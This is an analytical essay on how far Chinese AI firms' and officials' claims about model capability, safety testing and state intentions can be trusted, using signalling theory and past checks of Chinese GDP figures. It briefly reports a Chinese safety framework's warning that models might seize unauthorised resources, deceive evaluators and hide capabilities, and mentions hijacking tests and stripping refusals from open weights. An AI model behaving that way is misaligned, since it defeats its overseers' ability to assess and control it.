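# Can Chinese statements about AI safety and capabilities be taken at face value?

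## Who makes the claims and what taking them at face value means

On 16 June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released the language model GLM-5.2 and said its capability was "roughly" between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two models from the American developer Anthropic. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then ran the model on its own servers and published the results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Chinese companies and government bodies make many claims about their models' capabilities, cost and safety, and about the state's intentions, and outsiders can check some of these claims but not others.

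Taking a statement at face value means accepting it as accurate, complete and sincere without further checking. Whether people outside China can do this with Chinese statements about AI now matters a good deal. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models, between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. Businesses choose among these models partly on the basis of the developers' own descriptions. Diplomats similarly depend on official statements, and the Chinese and American governments have been preparing talks on AI safety since a summit in Beijing in May 2026.

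### The speakers

The claims that get the most attention abroad come from start-ups. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, startled investors in January 2025 with its R1 model. Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun are among the start-ups that Chinese media and investors nicknamed the "AI tigers". Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University and sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026, so its announcements now reach shareholders as well as users. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance build models while running much larger businesses. Huawei also makes AI chips, and according to Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, it releases models mostly to show what those chips can do. The start-ups are not entirely separate from the large firms, since Alibaba is a lead investor in Moonshot.

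The companies formally answer to their owners and to Chinese law. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, writes that the developers increasingly "answer to Beijing", citing state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The two committees also want Washington to build up an American alternative to Chinese models, so they have a stake in the dispute. Their evidence shows that officials have leverage over the companies, but not that officials write or approve a table of test scores.

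Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that its later model GLM-5.3 had identified, then took the list down, and now says it will publish such findings through state databases. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, sees this as a sign that even a company willing to disclose needs the government's permission. On other matters, companies seem to have some choice about how much they disclose. Colville compared what Chinese developers wrote in 2026 about their models misbehaving during training, and found DeepSeek the most forthcoming and MiniMax the most opaque.

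A layer of research bodies sits between the companies and the state. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) belongs to the industry ministry and tests models. It has widened its safety benchmark to cover risks from the most advanced systems, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has government backing, evaluates models for safety and also has close ties to a team that builds them. Both belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found the comparison only partly apt. CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions with an address at Tsinghua University. It mainly represents China abroad and does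 not test models itself, though several of its members do. Its leaders say the government supports it, and the paper finds this credible, but nobody outside has established what the relationship is. A statement from CnAISDA is therefore weaker evidence of state policy than its name suggests.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator with the most say over AI services, is as much a Party organ as a government one. DigiChina's *China's Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization* describes it as one structure with two names, a state information office and the office of a Party commission on cyberspace. Accounts differ on who chairs that commission. Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China* names President Xi Jinping, but three official sources told the South China Morning Post that Xi had handed the post to Cai Qi, his chief of staff (*Xi Jinping's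 chief of staff is China's new internet tsar, sources say*). Either way, the chair is one of the Party's top leaders. Lingua Sinica also lists the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, as a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, so one senior official is involved in both AI regulation and political messaging.

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, works under the CAC's supervision. According to Geopolitechs's *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has held back from new binding law since its rules on generative AI and has kept its influence through the committee's regular updates to a safety framework. A TC260 document therefore carries official weight but is not necessarily binding.

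Several ministries also speak about AI, and they answer to the State Council, China's cabinet. The foreign ministry led the Chinese side at the first intergovernmental talks with the United States on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts at least eight official Chinese bodies with an interest in AI, including the foreign ministry, the army and the Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence and counter-intelligence. The paper finds that none of them has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and that the US government has much the same gap. So a reader who sees "China's position" on AI risk should ask which agency drafted it, and whether that agency can make a company comply.

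The most senior people making these claims are China's leaders. Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the first he had attended in person, according to Vaid's *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (2026). State media report such speeches admiringly. The state broadcaster's account, which a Fudan University centre reprinted in CGAIG's *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), said Xi had "reflected deeply" on the technology. Local governments pass on companies' claims in a similar way. Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) repeats the company's line, citing unnamed "international comprehensive tests" and "industry insiders". When a government site repeats a company's claim like this, the two sites count as only one source.

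The speakers also disagree with one another. In September 2026 Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute under the same Beijing municipal government, argued in a Party newspaper that nobody should build or deploy superintelligence until it is sure to be controllable. Colville notes that Tang Jie of Z.ai has named superintelligence as the company's goal. A month after Zeng's article, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua, published a partly critical safety assessment of a DeepSeek model. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (Geo News, 2026) called the assessment unusual for a Chinese group.

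### Five kinds of claim

**Capability.** Most claims about what a model can do are test scores or comparisons with a named rival. On its page for the model family, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, Z.ai calls GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. It reports a score of 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of real-world tasks in a command-line terminal, compared with 85.0 for Claude Opus 4.8.

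A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. Many benchmarks are public, so anyone can repeat the measurement. But the questions and answers also circulate online and can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well from memory. Researchers call this contamination. A held-out benchmark guards against it by keeping the tasks private. In CAISI's PortBench, for example, a model has to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language, and the testers check the result against hidden cases. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which develops tests with CAISI, said that models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely. (CAISSI is CAISI under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) With a held-out benchmark, however, readers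 cannot inspect the questions, so they have to trust the tester instead of the developer.

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which makes it much easier for outsiders to test. Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its output for a given input, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model. CAISI did not need Z.ai's cooperation to test GLM-5.2, whereas outsiders can reach a closed model only through a service its developer controls. Chinese companies and officials usually call open-weight models "open source", though many specialists reserve that term for models whose developers also release the training data and code, which few developers anywhere do.

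Z.ai says that a design change in GLM-5.2 cuts the arithmetic needed for each token (a short chunk of text) by a factor of 2.9 when the model handles a million tokens at once. The Beijing city page claims more broadly that Z.ai has avoided the "brute-force" approach of investing in massive computing power. Engineers can examine the first claim in the published model, but they can't use the model to settle the second because it includes no record of the chips used to train it.

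Claims of the second sort carry political weight because of US export controls. In October 2022 the US government restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for training language models, and of chipmaking equipment. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the government had since tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. A company that says it needed few chips, or only Chinese ones, is also sending Washington a message about whether the controls work.

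DeepSeek states in a general document about its models that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). A reader learns from this that testing takes place, but not which model DeepSeek tested or how. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm that audited Chinese disclosures, did not count such general statements and looked for results it could match to a named model, according to The Indian Express's *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

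Many safety claims concern safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. Developers train some safeguards into the model and add others around it, such as filters that screen what users type. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can leave out the filters and, with some effort, remove the trained refusals. A claim about such a model's safeguards therefore holds only for the version the developer ships or hosts.

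What counts as harmful also varies. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, the CAC's 2023 rules require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that damages the national image. A Chinese safety test may cover political speech as well as, say, help with dangerous chemicals.

**Perception of risk.** Officials also say which dangers they see. The September 2026 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, drafted at TC260, warns that models might acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide their capabilities. American and British researchers worry about the same things. The warning shows that the concern has reached an official document, but not how strongly anyone in power holds it.

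Some Chinese statements are promises about future conduct. At the Shanghai conference, Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI amid speculation that safety worries might lead regulators to stop open-source releases, according to Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026). In Lima in 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries so far.

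### Accurate, complete, sincere

"Face value" bundles together three questions, and a statement can do well on one of them and badly on another.

A claim is accurate if it is true as worded. Z.ai's comparison with the two Claude models applied "under similar token consumption", meaning when the models generate about the same amount of text to do the work. Anyone who repeats the comparison without that condition is making a different claim, and a test that ignores it does not quite test what Z.ai wrote.

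An accurate claim can still mislead if it is incomplete. Z.ai's page for GLM-5.2 highlights a benchmark on which the model comes within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai's fuller launch figures, which The Decoder covered in *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, also include SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming tasks on which GLM-5.2 reached half of Opus 4.8's score. Even if both figures are right, someone who read only the first would have a mistaken idea of how close the two models are. Z.ai deserves credit for publishing the second. But CAISI, which reproduced two of the company's reported scores, found no self-reported results on cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Z.ai may have run tests in these areas without publishing the results.

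Taking a statement at face value includes assuming that it is sincere. Sincerity matters a lot for a statement about risk but hardly at all for a test score, which is right or wrong whatever the company privately thinks. It is also much harder to judge, partly because an institution can contain people with different motives. Singer and colleagues judged that leading experts in CnAISDA are concerned about catastrophic risks, but that the government probably backs the association mainly because it wants a place in international discussions. Both judgements could be right, in which case the same sentence in a CnAISDA statement would be sincere from its author but less so from the government.

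For a promise, the practical question is whether the speaker will keep it. A leader can mean what he says in July and still change course by winter. The House committees cite reports, which they do not confirm in their foreword, that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions would be hard to reconcile with Xi's words in Shanghai. Outsiders can track Xi's promise by watching whether Chinese developers keep publishing the weights of their best models, but they have no similar way to track the Lima understanding.

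## Why developers and officials might overstate, understate or stay silent

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. "We take safety seriously" is cheap talk, and so is much of what diplomats say about AI. Cheap talk can still be informative, depending on what the speaker wants the listener to do.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain this with a job applicant called Sally. An employer has one demanding job and one easy job, and only Sally knows how able she is. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would struggle in the demanding one, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and performance is hard to monitor, Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will say she is able either way, so the employer learns nothing from her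 answer.

Z.ai publishes a prompt for running GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems. CAISI used it in its tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The developer and the tester both want the model to run properly, so advice of this kind is easy to believe. A general assurance about safety is harder to believe, because a careless company would also want people to believe it.

Many statements fall between these two cases. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker with a moderate reason to exaggerate can still convey rough information, but not precise information. Suppose a model's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, nobody can check it, and the developer wants buyers to think it is 10 points better than it is. Buyers can't trust an exact figure, because the developer would inflate it. In the simplest version of the theory,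 they can trust a statement about whether quality is above or below 30. Buyers who hear "above" assume 65, the midpoint of that range, and buyers who hear "below" assume 15. If the model's quality is 25, the developer wants buyers to think it is 35. Since 15 is closer to 35 than 65 is, the developer truthfully says "below". If the developer wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, no statement about quality is credible.

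*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* shows that when lying has bad consequences for the speaker, such as embarrassment if someone finds out, speakers tend to exaggerate and informed listeners discount what they hear. A developer's description of its model as "leading" may work like this. Rivals all use the word, so a company that described itself more modestly might look worse than it is.

### How much a claim should change a reader's mind

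Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can quantify the difference between weak and strong claims. If 50 out of 100 AI companies have done serious safety testing, a reader who knows nothing else about one of them should put the chance that it tested at 50%.

Suppose that 50 of 100 companies have run a test, and that 90% of the testers say they did, as do 60% of the non-testers. That makes 45 true claims and 30 false ones, so the chance that a company making the claim has tested is 60%, only ten points higher than before it made the claim. Suppose instead that the claim takes a form that 80% of testers use but only 10% of non-testers, such as publishing full results along with the code needed to repeat the test. That makes 40 true claims and 5 false ones, and the chance rises to 89%.

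These percentages are invented, but the reasoning holds for any figures. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often honest speakers make the claim than dishonest ones do. In the example, the ratio is 1.5 to 1 for the bare statement and 8 to 1 for the detailed publication. Two careful readers can still disagree about the same document because they started with different estimates. Someone who began at 20% would move to 27% after hearing the bare statement and to 67% after seeing the detailed publication.

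Evidence from eBay suggests that checkable claims tend to come from better sellers. *Does Cheap Talk Affect Market Outcomes* (2019) examined listings from 2005 and 2006 in which sellers promised to give money to charity. Sellers who made promises buyers could not verify had lower quality ratings than sellers whose donations were verifiable. Buyers seem to have noticed, since the unverifiable listings were less likely to sell, although they fetched higher prices when they did. An AI developer has more at stake in its reputation than most eBay sellers, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

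### Signals that cost something

A claim can become credible if insincere speakers would find it too difficult to make. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the classic account, in which employers treat education as evidence of ability, even if it teaches nothing useful, because abler people can earn a degree with less effort. An act that takes everyone the same effort doesn't help an observer tell people apart.

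*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) applies the idea to states. Leaders can tie their own hands with a public promise that would be politically damaging to break, or sink costs at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two more types. The speaker bears installment costs over time after making the commitment, and bears reducible costs at the start but can recover them later. In Quek's experiments, all four types improved credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey of members of Israel's parliament, in which tied hands and sunk costs both affected how these real decision-makers judged another side's resolve.

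*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four types to AI. A government or company ties its hands when it publicly commits to testing its models. It sinks costs when it builds test facilities or sets up a licensing system. Continuous checks on AI systems, or accounting for chip use in data centres, are installment costs because the expense is ongoing. Investment in models whose inner workings people can interpret is a reducible cost because the developer may earn some of it back.

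The study's examples from industry are American. OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's risks, known as a system card, when it launched the model in March 2023. Researchers received it well, but it was less effective as a sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had already pushed competitors to speed up or get around their own safety reviews. The study judged that Anthropic signaled its commitment more successfully by holding back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product, which meant giving up revenue. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

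In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a public commitment to pause training or delay releases when safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist argued that restraint by one company wouldn't help if its rivals carried on. *The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE, a University of Maryland centre, reports that two months later Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview while limiting access to selected partners. Limiting access cost Anthropic sales, which makes its stated concern more credible, but the announcement also advertised how powerful the model was.

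CSET warns that signals are easy to misread. A company may not mean to send one, or may weigh what it stands to lose differently from a government. Officials may misinterpret a message because they don't know the technology well enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Chinese military researchers who treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as an extension of American state power, although a private company had built it. An American who takes a Chinese start-up's blog post as Beijing's position could be making the same mistake.

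Their paper is about how Washington might reassure its adversaries that it won't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but the two problems it describes also apply to Chinese promises. After a "power shift", a country can have so much more to gain from breaking its word that consequences that look serious today become trivial. A "type shift" occurs when new leaders take over or the same leaders change their minds. Both problems limit how much anyone can infer from Xi's assurances about open-source AI, however sincere he was in July 2026.

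Outside pressure makes China's signals even harder to interpret. An article in Good Authority, a political science publication, argues that US threats and rewards give China good reason to cooperate in the short term, whatever its long-term aims. A benign government and a hostile one would then behave similarly. A warning about AI risk can also look like a tactic. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two competing developers, each with private evidence of danger, and finds that one may ignore even a strong warning from the other if it suspects exaggeration.

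### What silence means

If a company could easily publish a fact in its favour and doesn't, a reader might assume the worst. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument precise for speakers who can withhold a fact but can't lie about it.

Suppose test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every company knows its own. If nobody publishes, buyers assume that each company scores 50, the average, so any company above 50 gains by publishing. Once they do, buyers assume that the silent companies average 25, so everyone above 25 publishes too. This continues until only the worst company has any reason to stay silent, and buyers treat silence as a sign of the lowest score.

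The argument weakens quickly if publishing has a downside for the company. Suppose the downside is as bad as a 10-point drop in buyers' rating of the company. Companies below 20 then stay silent, and buyers assume that those companies average 10. If the downside is as bad as a 30-point drop, every company below 60 stays silent, including some that are better than average. A reader who assumed the worst about all of them would often be wrong.

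A company may not publish a test result for several reasons. It may not have run the test, which requires specialists and computing power. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an Asia Society collection of reports from the Shanghai conference, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write that several Chinese contacts blamed the chip shortage for limiting safety testing. Publishing may also create legal risk, for example if a company reports that its model found ways to attack software still in use. The company may also not know how people will react, since a high score on hacking tasks can impress customers and alarm regulators.

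A developer may not publish a safety test result, even one that cost it nothing, if no one asks for it. Buyers who choose a model for its price and coding ability won't punish a developer for saying nothing about its safeguards. Graylin and colleagues report that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance with government rules. A company that sees safety this way might satisfy the regulator and see no reason to tell anyone else. Most Chinese models are released without published safety results, so a developer that publishes none doesn't stand out much.

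More outside information doesn't necessarily help either. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosure is costly, a listener can end up worse off with more speakers or better outside evidence, because each speaker then discloses less. For instance, a developer that expects CAISI to test its model may not pay for its own tests.

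The strict inference can fail, as it does with GLM-5.2. Z.ai said nothing about hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of a model while it is using software tools to carry out tasks. A reader following Grossman and Milgrom would have taken that silence as a sign of poor results, but CAISI found that the model was probably more robust to such attacks than other open-weight models, although less so than the closed American models it tested. Silence about a standard coding benchmark would be more suspicious, since developers can run one cheaply and customers look for the score.

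### Who gains from which error

The speakers described earlier face different audiences, and the same company may have reason to exaggerate to one and play things down to another.

| Speaker | Audience | Motive | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with listed shares | Shareholders and future investors | Support the share price and raise capital | Overstates capability; leaves out weak results |
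| Developer seeking state money or contracts | Ministries, state funds, local governments | Look like a national champion | Overstates reliance on Chinese technology and compliance with policy |
| Developer selling abroad | Foreign businesses and regulators | Reassure customers who distrust Beijing | Overstates independence; says little about state ties or censorship |
| Company using restricted chips | US government, chip suppliers | Avoid penalties and keep its supply | Understates or hides the hardware it used |
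| Company seeking relief from US controls | American officials and visitors | Get the restrictions lifted | Overstates scarcity and the harm it does |
| Local official | Superiors in the Party and government | Promotion | Overstates innovation and jobs; stays silent about incidents |
| National leader or diplomat | Foreign governments, the Chinese public | Prestige and influence | Overstates openness and agreement at home |
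| Researcher at a state-backed institute | Foreign colleagues, domestic funders | Scientific standing and continued support | Stays silent on politically sensitive findings |

Z.ai shows how a stock market listing can give a developer reason to overstate its models' capabilities. According to CAISI, it was the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. Investors valued it at $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and at about $65 billion by mid-July, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million. Such a valuation depends on expected growth, so claims about how close each new model comes to Claude could affect the share price. Z.ai has also announced plans to list in Shanghai to raise more capital, which gives it another reason to impress investors.

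State support creates a different motive. According to Graylin and colleagues, DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, and its valuation depends on its reputation as a national champion and the expectation that the state will keep it going. A company in that position has reason to present its achievements as China's. Despite this motive, DeepSeek has publicly admitted that its models trail the American leaders.

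Foreign sales often give Chinese developers the opposite incentive, which is to tell customers that they are independent of the state, whether or not it is true. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese customers spend little on text-based AI services, and that developers increasingly depend on revenue from abroad. Central and local governments both want shares in start-ups, but companies planning to expand overseas often resist because state ownership could put foreign buyers off. A few go further and distance themselves from China itself. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) describes how Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, removed its online presence in China, moved to Singapore and laid off most of its Chinese staff after taking American investment.

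Regional leaders are accountable for jobs, growth in business and the tax base, innovation, and social stability, according to Graylin and colleagues. The first three give officials a career reason to publicise good news about local AI companies, as the Beijing government did when it praised GLM-5.2. The fourth discourages them from publicising accidents. National leaders also want influence abroad. In July 2026, 29 countries founded an intergovernmental AI organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai, which gives China's leaders an audience of developing countries for claims about the country's openness.

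American developers share many of these motives. They use benchmark scores to compete for investors and customers, and OpenAI's chief executive declared an internal "code red" in December 2025 after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks. They also want government business, and Patell and Guest note that the US defence department made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. American companies can also gain from exaggerating China's progress when they ask Washington for support. But they have no need to hide restricted chips, and no regulator tells them which country's chips to buy.

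### Why export controls push claims in both directions

A Chinese company that trained a model on smuggled chips can't say so without exposing itself and its suppliers. ChinaTalk mentions reports that DeepSeek was still training on smuggled Nvidia chips in late 2025. Renting computing power abroad has been less risky. Graylin and colleagues write that developers still train the most advanced Chinese models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class hardware, which they access through offshore partners. Even where this is legal, a developer may avoid drawing attention to it in case Washington bans it.

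The Chinese government encourages companies to talk up domestic chips. In August 2025 the CAC summoned leading technology firms and pressed them to order fewer of Nvidia's H20 chips and use Chinese ones instead, according to ChinaTalk. A company that announces a model trained on Huawei hardware pleases the regulator and supports the national goal of self-reliance. In conversation, practitioners at the Shanghai conference described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the international leaders. Their assessment is somewhat more credible because it went against the official message.

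Chinese developers can also benefit from emphasizing a shortage of chips. Chinese contacts told Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let Chinese developers have more computing power, since companies short of chips are more likely to cut corners. This may be true, but people who wanted more chips would have reason to say it either way. The most common request Graylin heard was to remove Chinese companies from American sanctions and export-control lists.

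Companies can argue for lifting the chip controls by either boasting or pleading. "We don't need your chips" suggests that the controls are pointless, while "we can't afford to test our models" suggests that they are dangerous. Readers therefore can't correct for bias by assuming that companies always overstate or always understate their abilities. It helps to know whom a company was addressing, and to compare what it tells investors with what it tells American visitors.

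### Limits on what Chinese firms and researchers may say

Some gaps in the record result from the law rather than a decision to mislead. China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities in network products require manufacturers to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days and restrict what anyone may publish about them before a fix is available. These rules may help explain why Z.ai withdrew its public list of vulnerabilities and chose to use state databases. The revised state secrets law, in force since May 2024, also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", a loosely defined category of information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if released. Researchers whose work involves government bodies may find it safer to say nothing.

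Political limits are harder to see from outside. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that in practice "safety" means security and control of information, so results on politically sensitive content may go only to the CAC. Researchers can raise dangers that the authorities already recognise, as Zeng Yi did in a Party newspaper article on superintelligence, but publishing a finding that embarrassed a ministry or a favoured company would be riskier. Outsiders who see only published work can't tell how many such findings exist.

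The limits make even direct answers hard to interpret. Heads of Chinese AI companies told Graylin that the government wasn't pressing them to stop releasing model weights. But Reuters and the Financial Times had reported that officials had met large technology companies about the possible restrictions on overseas access. Graylin suggests that the companies might not yet have known, officials might have disagreed, or the plan might have been narrower than a general end to open weights. The company heads might also have known and felt unable to say so.

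### What favours accuracy

Open weights are the strongest check on exaggeration. A company that publishes them knows that competitors, customers and foreign governments can start testing the model within days. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 only 22 days after the release. A developer whose model is much weaker than it claimed would do better to keep the weights closed. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for, and a downloadable model is hard to fake. But the weights don't show what the model cost to train or what safety tests the company ran.

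Engineers have reputations to protect as well. ChinaTalk observed that Chinese developers had become much less secretive by the end of 2025, and drew much of its reporting on Moonshot's Kimi K2 model from blogs and comments by the company's engineers. Technical readers can test the methods described in such posts, and an engineer whose results nobody can repeat may struggle to find collaborators or a better job. A company's marketing department faces less of this pressure, so a detailed technical report usually deserves more trust than the announcement that accompanies it.

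A share listing encourages optimism, but it also makes some false statements illegal. Under Hong Kong's Companies (Winding Up and Miscellaneous Provisions) Ordinance, directors who authorise a prospectus, the document that offers shares to the public, are liable for investors' losses from untrue statements in it and can also face criminal charges. A statement that is misleading in its context counts as untrue, so a selective figure can carry the same legal risk as a false one. The figures in Z.ai's prospectus are therefore stronger evidence than the same figures would be in a press release.

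Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Ordinance prohibits a listed company from knowingly or carelessly spreading false or misleading information that is likely to affect its share price. In principle this could cover a blog post about a new model, but a claim that the model ranks "roughly" between two rivals would be hard to disprove in court, unlike a revenue figure. Unlisted developers such as DeepSeek have no prospectus, so outsiders have to look for other evidence to check their claims about costs and hardware.

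## How earlier Chinese official figures and promises held up when checked

Outsiders have carefully checked some of the earlier figures and promises that Chinese officials issued on subjects other than AI. Most of this work is on economic growth, because economists can compare the official rate with tax receipts, household spending and satellite images. Claims about technology and promises to other governments have had fewer good tests.

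### Economic growth

Local statistics bureaus collect much of the data behind China's gross domestic product (GDP). Local governments fund these bureaus and promote their staff, and local leaders' careers depend partly on growth. The National Bureau of Statistics in Beijing knows this and adjusts the local figures downward. From 2003, the provinces' reported GDPs added up to more than the national figure, and the gap settled at about 5% after 2006.

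Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, examined whether Beijing was lowering the provinces' output figures enough. They compared official industrial output with receipts from value-added tax, which firms pay on the value they add at each stage of production. Most of this money goes to the central government, so a province that overstated its receipts would owe Beijing money it had never collected. If the tax rules and their enforcement stay the same, receipts should grow about as fast as output, but after 2007 they grew more slowly. In 2013 and 2014 receipts from industry rose at about half the official rate for industrial output, and in 2015 and 2016 they fell.

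Chen and colleagues then recalculated GDP using the tax figures for industry and for wholesale and retail trade, with a matching adjustment for construction. They found that GDP grew by an average of 9.7% a year from 2010 to 2016, before adjusting for inflation, compared with the official 11.5%. If the 2009 figure was right, the official GDP figure for 2016 was about 12% too high.

The four economists also built a statistical model of how industrial output moved with electricity use, rail freight, trade and other indicators up to 2008, and used it to predict output in later years. David Dollar, an economist whose comment was published with the paper, pointed out that one version of this model put the overstatement of growth at only 0.6 percentage points a year. The tax method and the model disagreed mainly about 2010 and 2011, when tax exemptions for exporters may have held down receipts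 even as output rose. For 2012 to 2016, the tax method put the overstatement at 1.3 points a year and the model put it at 1.0. Dollar concluded that the official growth rate had been about one point too high. Chang-Tai Hsieh, one of the four economists, said in the same discussion that he didn't think Chinese statistics were far from the truth, and that he had once found similar inconsistencies in Singapore's.

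Dollar saw no large distortion in the GDP figures of the big coastal provinces, such as Guangdong and Zhejiang, but ten provinces in the north-east and the interior had overstated their GDP by at least 5% on both methods. Two of the ten, Liaoning and Inner Mongolia, admitted to inflating their figures after the authorities arrested local leaders for corruption. Liaoning's new total was 22% below the previous year's and Inner Mongolia's was 11% below, whereas Chen and colleagues had estimated overstatements of 9% and 15%. The new totals may be too low. Wei Xiong, who also commented on the paper, noted that the new leaders could get more money from Beijing by making their provinces look poorer.

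Official figures have sometimes been too low as well as too high. In *Are Chinese Growth and Inflation Too Smooth?*, Nakamura, Steinsson and Liu (2016) estimated how fast living standards really rose from the share of their budgets that families spent on food, which falls as families get richer. They compared rich and poor households in the same year to see how much more income goes with a given fall in that share, then applied the result to the fall over time. They found that the official figures overstated consumption growth in the 2000s, when inflation was higher than reported, but understated it in the 1990s.

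Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared countries' reported GDP growth with satellite measurements of light at night, which tend to increase with economic activity and are hard for a government to fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so that a government reports 2.7% when the true figure is 2%. He used data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute. The 35% figure is an average for autocracies and doesn't measure China's own error. The tax-based estimate for China is lower, at about 19% of true growth.

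### Why the growth studies disagree

Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, also used night lights but reached the opposite conclusion. They tested whether growth had collapsed in late 2015, as many financial commentators believed. They started with electricity production, rail freight and bank loans, the three indicators that Li Keqiang, later China's premier, had told an American diplomat he relied on because the official statistics were "man-made". They used differences in light between provinces to set the weights, which came out at 59% for bank loans, 33% for electricity and 8% for freight. Freight fell sharply in 2015 but lending kept growing, so they estimated growth of 8.2% for the last quarter (margin of error 7.1% to 9.2%). The official rate was 6.6% on the same scale.

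The conflict with the other studies is smaller than it looks, because Clark and colleagues converted their index into a growth rate by matching it to official GDP growth up to 2012. Any steady overstatement already in the official figures would therefore carry over into their estimates, though their method could still detect a hidden collapse in 2015. It also depends heavily on bank loans. Hsieh pointed out that new credit doesn't always pay for new investment, since firms may borrow from a bank to replace money they would have raised elsewhere.

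The other studies rely on assumptions too. Chen and colleagues assumed the official figures before 2008 were roughly accurate and used the official price indices, which Nakamura and colleagues had found unreliable. Martinez got his baseline from democracies, whose economies may differ from China's in ways that affect how much light they produce. The studies also cover different years.

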